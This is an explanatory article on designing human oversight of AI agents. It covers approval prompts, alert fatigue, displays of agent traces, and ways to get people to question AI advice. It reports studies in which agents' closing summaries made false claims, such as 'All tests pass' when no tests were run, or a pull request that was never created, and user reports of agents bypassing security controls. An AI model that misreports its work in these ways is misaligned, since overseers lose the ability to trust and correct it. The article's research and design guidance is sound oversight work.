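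Doctors sometimes override an alert but still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). Taken at face value, these reasons mean that doctors acted on about 60% of the alerts they overrode, though some may have picked whichever reason was quickest to select.

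People can have good reasons for responding to alerts less often over time. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, doctors were more likely to override each additional alert about certain painkillers. One explanation is that the alerts also appeared for repeat prescriptions, when the doctor already knew the patient tolerated the drug. Claude Code users may likewise approve a familiar command because it has worked 40 times before. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* concludes that an override does not necessarily mean inattention or unsafe care, and advises managers not to rely on a single override rate.

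There is still evidence of alert fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. Because the study compared different nurses at one point in time and relied partly on their own reports, it can't establish that the alerts caused the difference.

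The most useful lesson from hospitals is probably that the quality of alerts matters. One medical centre's software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which later turned out to be clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer. If the new version kept all the significant alerts, their share rose from 8% to about a third, giving doctors a good reason to read each one. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly found, in simulations of AI agents that assumed a rate of fatigue, that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones matter.

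### Where to put a prompt

A prompt is worth showing when the harm it prevents is greater than the time it takes. As a rough test, ask before an action if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* is the chance that the person catches it, *H* is the harm that nobody can undo afterwards, and *c* is the cost of the interruption. (This ignores the cost of wrongly refusing a correct action.)

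Suppose 5% of the bookkeeper's refund requests are mistaken, the bookkeeper catches 60% of the mistakes when prompted, and each prompt takes a minute. If wrongly asking a supplier for €4,200 takes the firm five hours of apologies and phone calls to fix, a prompt saves nine minutes on average and is clearly worthwhile. It would still save about two minutes if the bookkeeper caught only 13.6% of the mistakes. If a mistaken request for €80 takes ten minutes to fix, a prompt saves an average of 18 seconds, which is less than the minute it takes.

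Reversibility and harm both affect *H*. Deleting a file does much less harm if the firm can restore it from a backup. Rarity affects *d*, because each routine prompt may make people less likely to read the important one. Suppose one coding session in 100 contains a dangerous action that would take 100 hours to repair. If 50 routine prompts cut the chance of catching it from 17% to 5%, they add about seven minutes of expected repair time per session, or roughly nine seconds per prompt, on top of the time spent clicking.

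For the bookkeeper's assistant, the three criteria might lead to these choices:

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Possible harm | How often | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open an invoice | Nothing to undo | Very little | Hundreds of times | Proceed and log it |
| Draft an email | Yes | Very little | Eleven times | Proceed |
| Ask for €80 back | Not after sending | Small | Ten times | Use an automatic check and a delay before sending |
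| Ask for €4,200 back | Not after sending | Moderate | Once a quarter | Show a prompt |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Perhaps not, once money has moved | Large | A few times a year | Show a prompt and require a second person |
| Delete the only copy of the ledger | No | Very large | Never needed | Refuse |

Some products already follow part of this logic. By default, Claude Code asks before certain deletions of critical folders, even in the mode that skips permission checks. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be rolled back, and how. For actions that can be rolled back, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, so the action needs no click.

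Another way to cut prompts is to limit what the agent can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running Claude Code in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, reduced prompts by 84%. This works only if someone has set the boundary correctly. Narrow standing permissions also help. "Always allow emails to existing suppliers about sums under €100" removes most of the bookkeeper's prompts without permitting the €4,200 request. In *Options, Not Clicks*, people granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when the software limited each one to a specific scope.

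The remaining prompts should ask about things that the person knows better than the checking model. When Anthropic examined the actions that its check had wrongly allowed, it found that the check had usually recognised the danger. Its mistake was to think that the user had already agreed. If someone asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), the agent can't be sure whether they mean only the copies on their own machine or also those on the shared server, but the person who asked can answer immediately. For the bookkeeper, the prompt might look like this:

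> **Ask this supplier to return €4,200?** You can't recall the email once it's sent. The assistant treated the second of two equal payments as a duplicate. Did you owe both?

People may also dismiss a prompt because it appears at the wrong time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. The bookkeeper should get this prompt while looking at the supplier's payments, with the invoice open beside it.

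A company shouldn't delete an approval prompt just because users almost always click "approve". If mistakes are rare, a useful prompt and a useless one can both have a 99% approval rate, and the company can only tell which it has by planting errors and checking whether users catch them.

Actions that are frequent, harmful and irreversible don't fit this scheme. If a large firm's assistant emails 200 requests a day for thousands of euros each, every request is serious enough to need a prompt, but nobody will read 200 prompts carefully. The firm would do better to hold the requests until the evening so that staff can withdraw the bad ones, or to cap how much the assistant can request in a day. If neither is possible, the firm shouldn't let the assistant send the requests.

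## Showing an agent's work so that errors can be found

An agent that rarely stops to ask leaves a person more to review at the end. When the bookkeeper returns, the assistant has opened hundreds of invoices and listed eleven duplicates, and the bookkeeper has to decide whether to believe the list. Agents display several kinds of evidence to help people make this decision.

| What the agent displays | What it is good for | What a reviewer can miss |
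|---|---|---|
| Plan | Catching a misunderstanding early | Steps the agent later skipped or changed |
| List of steps | Finding where something went wrong | One bad step among hundreds of good ones |
| Closing summary | Learning the result quickly | Most of what the agent did |
| Screenshots | Seeing what was on a page | Parts of the page the agent never scrolled to |
| Citations | Checking a fact at its source | Better sources that the agent didn't open |
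| Test results | Finding faults that somebody thought to test for | Faults that no test covers |

People use only some of the work an agent shows them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. The developers rarely watched an agent live, and most never read its reasoning while it worked. They reviewed the result instead, using four shortcuts: they assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

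These shortcuts make sense for a throwaway prototype, and at least one developer still read every line of code for serious projects. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the interviewers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and reviewing the hours-long jobs that agents do now is probably harder.

### What an agent leaves out of its summary

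The closing summary, which the agent writes, is often the main thing people read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared summaries with logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. The software around the model logs each action as it happens, so the logs can be used to check the summaries. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven. A model given only the summary scored 0.20 on average at identifying which types of action the log contained, where 1 is a perfect match.

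False or unsupported claims in an agent's summary are a more serious problem than omissions, since any summary has to leave out most of the log. In one session the agent wrote "All tests pass", although it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another it said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge new code), but the log contained no command that would create one. Researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for only 36. These came from claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so the share of unsupported claims overall is probably lower, and some unsupported claims may be true.

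The study also gives reason to doubt that developers can check an agent's work by reading its plan. Agents skipped an average of 28% of the steps they had planned. When an agent kept to its plan, its summary tended to match the log, but the further it strayed, the more its summary resembled the abandoned plan. A developer who compares the plan with the summary may therefore find that they agree, even though neither describes what the agent did. Straying from a plan isn't necessarily bad, and developers were no more likely to correct the work when an agent had done so. But someone who reads only the plan and summary can't tell whether the agent found a better approach or skipped something important.

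Users have also noticed agents' false reports. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and sorted 6,623 reported failures into 23 kinds. In 10.3% of these failures, the agent had misreported what it did, but a share of complaints doesn't show how often agents misreport. In a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, the failures they rated as most severe were generally those they expected to be hardest to notice, such as an agent bypassing a security control. Nobody tested whether the users would miss such failures, but their ratings are still a reason to distrust any design that leaves users to find the worst failures unaided.

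### Three studies of an agent's trace

If summaries are unreliable, one remedy is to show people what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

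In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Of the attempts that finished, the result was wrong in one of nine to put a pizza in an online cart, five of ten to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the trace, which listed three items added to the cart when the cart contained only two.

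Most participants found the trace wordy or repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer, so the researchers built three shorter displays for the second study. A **flowchart** showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. A **citation** display gave a short justification of the answer, with links to screenshots. A **specification** listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each requirement met. For a question about Friday train fares, one requirement might be that the agent had filtered the search to Fridays. For a question about the price of museum memberships, one assumption was that the user didn't want to include guests.

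| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

For some questions, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct answer. The comparison is rough because each display had its own three questions, and the specification's may have been easier.

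People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because the steps can be in a sensible order even when the agent carried one out badly. The specification directs attention to the answer instead, but some people found it hard to follow without knowing what the agent had done. People went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

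The third study combined the specification with the full trace. Selecting a requirement took the user to the matching text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with this interface and half with the ordinary trace. They judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface (37 of 48) and 73% with the ordinary trace (35 of 48).

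| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The whole gain came from two fewer false alarms. People caught wrong answers faster with the new interface, but they didn't catch any more of them. Their confidence also became less useful. With the ordinary trace, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so unease was a good reason to look again. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. With samples this small, chance could have affected the results a lot, and the true gain in speed in particular could be zero.

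The green ticks may explain some of the misplaced confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. One participant reasoned that the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense, so the results were probably right. The test may have understated the benefits of the new interface, because participants could browse the web and many did the task themselves, which few people would do in everyday use.

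### Silent defects and visible failures

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined how people check an agent's code. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained a silent defect, a fault that the automatic checks did not catch, in two others. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

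One task called for a function that adds up each club member's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations. The agent's version ignored refunds, so for a member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund, it returned $50 instead of zero.

To expose the fault, a participant had to enter a charge with an equal refund or read the code that handled refunds. They then had to recognise that $50 was the wrong total, correct the code and test it again. Rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its code might not have revealed the fault. Testing a cancelled charge would not have revealed it either, because the code handled cancellations correctly.

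Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had made some effort to check:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
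| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this sequence. The largest drop is between the first two rows, where people ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the fault. They had the evidence but failed to recognise it in only five cases. An interface that suggested what to test would therefore probably have helped more people than one that presented their existing results more clearly.

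The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed the defect in another task, where the agent's code merged back-to-back classes that should have stayed separate. Average confidence was 4.50 on the refund task and 4.08 on the class task, a small difference given how much worse people did. In the second half of the session, after seeing how their first three solutions had done, people fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28% in the first half, but their confidence barely changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

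Visible failures were much harder to ignore, partly because nobody could move on until the checks passed. A visible failure might also make people more careful with the next task. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, people fixed 12 of 24 defects (50%). When they completed one correct task in between, they fixed one of 11 (9%). The gap remained after adjusting for task difficulty, which fits the idea that a single success may be enough to restore trust. But the two figures come from groups of only 12 and six people. Across all participants, people fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%), so the 9% figure would need to be confirmed in a larger study before it could support a design rule.

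Catching a silent error often requires looking beyond the output. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a study of agents doing office tasks, reviewers who checked only the output succeeded in one of ten cases. Those who also looked at the agent's workflow succeeded in four of eight, and those who compared different sources, such as the output and the original request, succeeded in 17 of 23. In one task, the agent read a list of existing reviews but never used it to filter out old ones before updating a spreadsheet. The mistake was hard to see in the spreadsheet, but the workflow showed that the two steps weren't connected. The reviewers chose how to check, so those who compared sources might already have been more careful.

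### Watching an agent as it works

Some agents let people watch them work live, which gives people a chance to stop a mistake before it does harm. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* with 16 web pages, each designed to manipulate visitors in a different way. On one page, for example, a box allowing data sharing was already ticked. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, a web agent, doing the other eight. They could reject the agent's actions by skipping the task.

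Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they watched the agent. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published rates show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a worse result in two.

The agent itself accounts for part of the higher average. In an earlier test without human supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user at the other five. Those five are a better test of what the watchers contributed, because the agent left the decision to them. On these, people avoided 33% of the manipulations when working alone and 54% when watching the agent. The rate rose from 33% to 80% for pre-ticked boxes, but fell from 40% to 25% for pages that falsely implied that visitors had to create an account.

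Watching the agent helped people avoid manipulation but not notice it. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when watching, up from 59% when working alone. Many avoided a trick only because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

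The screen layout added to the problem. The agent's written plan was on one side and the browser on the other, and eight people said they switched back and forth and often missed actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent did things. One assumed that the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest, and asked whether that was correct. A short reason beside the chosen product, with the main alternatives, would have answered the question without a second panel. The recordings may also have made people more passive than a live agent would, since viewers could pause or skip but couldn't take over.

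### What to put on the page

An interface should usually list requirements and assumptions before steps. The specification had the highest detection rate in the Microsoft comparison, and participants particularly liked the assumptions. An agent can't highlight an error it hasn't noticed, but it can state an assumption without knowing it is false. The bookkeeper's assistant missed the note about instalments, so it couldn't have pointed to it, but it could have reported that it treated any two equal payments to one supplier as duplicates. The bookkeeper might then have remembered a supplier who bills in instalments.

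An agent's interface should show the evidence for a claim beside it. *HANSEL* (Zhang, 2026) describes a tool that extracts the web pages behind an agent's answer and keeps them live, with the agent's search filters still applied. A user who sees that the agent searched the wrong location can correct it there and get the right results. In a test with 14 people, the tool significantly reduced the time and effort of checking. But the Microsoft studies found that faster checking doesn't necessarily catch more errors.

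A claim about an outcome needs a link to the action that verified it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking such claims when the log contains no such action, so "All tests pass" might carry the label "no test run found". The software should take this information from the log, because if the model fills it in, users may see another green tick that only repeats the model's mistake. Mittal and colleagues similarly recommend evidence recorded by the system, such as screenshots or a short video replay, instead of the agent's report.

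Users also need to know what the agent did not check. In the search for tuna appetizers, the agent usually failed because it never scrolled through the appetizer section, and a list of completed actions doesn't draw attention to a missing one. Participants in the Microsoft studies wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and some wondered whether it had overlooked better sources. Software can count unopened pages, skipped rows and requirements without a test, but it can't list risks that nobody thought of, so a short list of unchecked items doesn't prove that the rest is fine.

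An interface should make known failures stand out. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, which draws an agent's work as a branching diagram and highlights errors in red. In a user study, one user asked an agent to compare two interface designs and present the result as a web page. Three red errors in one branch showed the user that the agent had finished its research but failed to produce the page, and needed permission to write files. This one example doesn't show how often red highlights lead people to the cause of a failure.

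Red highlights also miss silent defects. People who get used to the highlights may take a trace without red as proof that the work is correct, just as developers do with passing tests. A separate mark for "not verified" would make that mistake less likely.

For the bookkeeper, the top of the results page might look like this:

> **11 possible duplicates**
> **Assumed:** two equal payments to one supplier are a duplicate.
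> **Compared:** supplier and amount for all 11.
> **Not checked:** whether any supplier bills in instalments.
> **Not opened:** the second page of three invoices, including the one for €4,200.

The last line should come from the log. If the model had opened page two but overlooked the note, that line would wrongly reassure the bookkeeper about the €4,200 invoice, but the bookkeeper could still see and question the assumption. Selecting the €4,200 payment should open both payments and the full invoice side by side.

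### Detail that overwhelms and summaries that conceal

The agent took more than 400 steps to produce that page. The bookkeeper would need over half an hour to read them all at five seconds a step. A one-line summary would take two seconds to read, but it would probably omit the assumption that caused the mistake. The agent that made the mistake is often the one that decides which steps to include in a shorter record.

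People can miss an agent's errors when they see too little detail or too much. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) cites research in which people overlooked critical errors when the intermediate steps were hidden and the final output looked stable. It also cites work suggesting that people accept an AI system's output by default when checking seems to take more effort than it is worth. A bookkeeper might therefore approve the list because nothing looks wrong or because checking it would take all morning.

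The usual compromise is a short overview with links to the details. Participants in the second Microsoft study asked for this, and the third interface provided it, but people using it still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. The overview may have been too persuasive, or people may have followed too few links. The full trace should remain available. When eight participants ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, the full trace came first on average, although the group as a whole liked it least.

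A better compromise might be to collapse routine steps and show in full anything that rests on an assumption, lacks verification or is hard to undo. The bookkeeper would see the eleven suspected duplicates in full and a single line for the other 389 invoices. None of these studies tried this arrangement, so a company would have to test whether it helps people catch more errors.

It would do little to help the bookkeeper find the twelfth duplicate, which the agent never listed and which would be among the 389 collapsed invoices. Opening 20 of those invoices at random would give the bookkeeper about a 5% chance of finding it. Comparing the ledger with the suppliers' own account statements would be a much better method, because the statements don't depend on what the agent noticed. The results page could offer that comparison next to the line for the 389 invoices.

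## Prompting people to question AI advice

Many AI systems give a person one recommendation to accept or reject instead of a long trace to review. The bookkeeper might see only "Duplicate payment: ask for €4,200 back". With so little to read, the main difficulty is getting people to question the advice at all without making them reject good advice. Designers can try four main approaches.

| Interface choice | How it should help | What can go wrong |
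|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Gives the person reasons to examine | Good-sounding reasons make wrong advice more convincing |
| Displayed confidence | Shows which advice needs checking | People miss the mistakes the AI is confident about |
| Forced thought | Makes the person think before accepting | It takes time, and people follow less good advice |
| Warning | Reminds the person that the AI can be wrong | People ignore it, or reject more good advice |

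### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Explanations once seemed an obvious way to get people to question AI advice, since someone who sees bad reasons should reject the conclusion. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). They asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone (84% on the reviews and 65% on the test questions). Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that had influenced it most.

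Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, with about 100 online participants in each condition. On beer reviews, people got 89% right when the AI showed its confidence without an explanation and 88% when it also explained its choice. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by a researcher did no better than the AI's, which suggests that poor quality was not the main problem.

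This matters more with language models because they usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult two-choice questions with answers from an invented model called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
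|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

The percentages for wrong answers are high because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the differences between the rows are more informative. Explanations made people accept more of both right and wrong answers, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of this reduction in wrong answers accepted. Explanations also made people less curious. They would have asked a follow-up question 65% of the time when a wrong answer came alone, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation.

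Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly in 37% of cases, against 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Careful people may open more links, so not all of the difference can be attributed to the sources. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which users can't count on elsewhere.

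### Explanations help when they make checking cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes a reason for these disappointing results. A person who receives advice can accept it, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check it. People weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain. If checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, many will accept the advice unchecked.

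Suppose an AI assistant flags an invoice as a duplicate, there is a 2% chance it is wrong, and the bookkeeper would lose an hour to a mistake. A check that always catches the mistake saves 1.2 minutes on average, before subtracting the time spent checking. If the assistant explains only that "the supplier and amount match", the bookkeeper still has to find both invoices, which might take four minutes, more than the check saves. If it shows the two invoices side by side with "instalment 1 of 2" and "instalment 2 of 2" highlighted, checking takes ten seconds and is worthwhile.

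Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. The AI's explanation was a highlighted path to the exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide and hard to solve by hand, it led people to accept wrong exits less often.

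Written directions such as "left, left, up, right" did not help, presumably because they were tedious to follow. Highlights that stopped at the wall or changed colour there worked better than ordinary highlights, although only 31 people saw these two versions. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when they earned more for a correct answer.

The account made one wrong prediction, that explanations would also help in medium mazes. This reveals a weakness, because a supporter can always say that a failed explanation didn't make checking easy enough. The last of the five studies partly addresses this by measuring how much money people thought an explanation was worth. They valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow, as the account predicts.

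Explanations also help more with mazes because anyone can see that a path crosses a wall, whereas a wrong answer to a law question can come with a sensible argument. Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment fits this distinction. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. With only three contradictory explanations, other differences between the questions may have contributed to this gap.

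An explanation is most useful when it includes something that would look wrong if the advice were wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found explanations had no significant effect on the performance of people working with AI. That average probably combines explanations that made checking easier with others that only added text.

### Displaying confidence

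A confidence score is meant to show people which of the AI's answers to check most carefully. This works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In the beer review task, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, so someone who checked only those reviews could have caught all seven. But the score would have encouraged them to accept the eighth. The model's raw scores were also unreliable, so the researchers had to correct them before showing them to anyone.

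People who saw the AI's advice and its confidence score got 89% of the beer reviews right, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. Nobody saw the advice without the score, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the score.

Chat assistants usually express confidence in words, and the wording strongly affects whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, too few for small differences between phrases to mean much.

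Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in a more realistic setting. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an invented AI search engine that was right half the time. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The hedges were placed at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong.

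| Group | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 64% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 68% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 73% |
| No AI | 74% |

Only the first-person hedges produced a significant improvement over the AI without hedges. They also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has a reason to avoid first-person hedges.

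People without the AI did well because nearly all of them searched the web, while far fewer people searched when they had an AI answer. The AI was wrong half the time, which is unusually often, so this comparison doesn't mean people are generally better off without AI advice. But it does show that the hedges mostly undid harm caused by the AI's answers.

### Making people think first

A designer can change when the advice appears instead of adding information. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed this idea from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt snap judgements. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

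Some participants saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with the AI's confidence. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, click a button to see it, or decide before seeing it, with the option to revise their choice afterwards. The researchers found no significant differences between these three ways of forcing people to think, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced thought |
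|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people seem to have followed good advice less often. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Vasconcelos and colleagues later pointed out the same trade-off and suggested that forcing people to think works by changing how much effort each option takes.

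User ratings would be a poor way to choose between these designs, because the more people liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Forcing people to think helped some more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. It rose from 3% to 6% among people who enjoy it less, which could be chance. Both groups got better at identifying the ingredient.

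Making people stop and think also uses up time that the AI was supposed to save. A 30-second wait before each of 400 invoices would take the bookkeeper more than three hours, but a wait before only the eleven suspected duplicates would take less than six minutes. Having the bookkeeper decide before seeing the AI's answer makes sense only for the €4,200 payment. The assistant could display the supplier's invoices with the question "Did the firm owe both payments?" and show its own answer after the bookkeeper responds.

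### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

A warning is the easiest of the four options to add. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants decided whether each patient was ill by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in an image of tissue. They classified 60 samples with an AI's recommendation displayed above each one. The AI was wrong on ten samples, all with the same 60–40 split between the two colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

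In the first experiment, 175 students either read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, read that 80% were correct, or received no figure. In the second, half of the 198 online participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated the second with 243 new participants and added a group that never had the AI's help. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

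| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The information had small effects in the first two experiments. Partial eta squared was 0.043 in the first and 0.039 in the second. This is roughly the share of the variation in errors associated with the difference between groups, once other factors are set aside. It rose to 0.145 in the third experiment, but mainly because people without the AI made so few errors.

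Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. Their first experiment offers only weak support for this, because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group given no figure, but only in the second half of the samples with AI advice.

The third experiment is the most important because the general warning that had worked in the second made no significant difference while the AI was on. Across the two experiments combined, error rates were about 24% with the warning and 32% without it, so the warning may have a modest effect that one experiment can easily miss. After the AI was turned off, unwarned people still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, but warned people did not. This is some evidence that a warning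 stops people from adopting an AI's mistakes as their own, though the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was again not significant.

People needed to know which recommendations were wrong more than how many were. In the first experiment, the group that wasn't told the AI's error rate estimated it at 22%, close to the true 17%, but still followed its bad advice more than the others did. A general warning doesn't show people that the mistakes all involve one kind of sample.

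The warnings didn't noticeably increase errors when the AI was right, probably because the task was easy. Anyone who doubted a recommendation could look at the cells, and people without the AI classified most samples almost perfectly. When people can't easily see the right answer, doubt is more likely to make them reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

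### Do professionals do better?

All of these experiments used students or paid online participants, who might question advice less than an expert would. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested physicians in two experiments. An AI wrongly classified patients as more or less sensitive to an invented treatment, and the physicians decided whether to give it. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in one experiment and did not work for anyone in the other.

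Vinas and colleagues found that the physicians in both experiments trusted the classifications and did not use the available information to override them. In the second experiment, they also did not realise that the treatment was useless. The treatment was invented, so the physicians had no prior knowledge of it to draw on. The hospital doctors who overrode drug alerts, however, often knew something about the patient that the software didn't, and expertise may help most in such cases.

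The AI in these experiments sorted patients into groups, so the results may not carry over to written advice from a language model. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026) lists a study that found evidence of automation bias in physicians using language models, but that finding doesn't show which of the four designs would help them.

### When a warning adds errors

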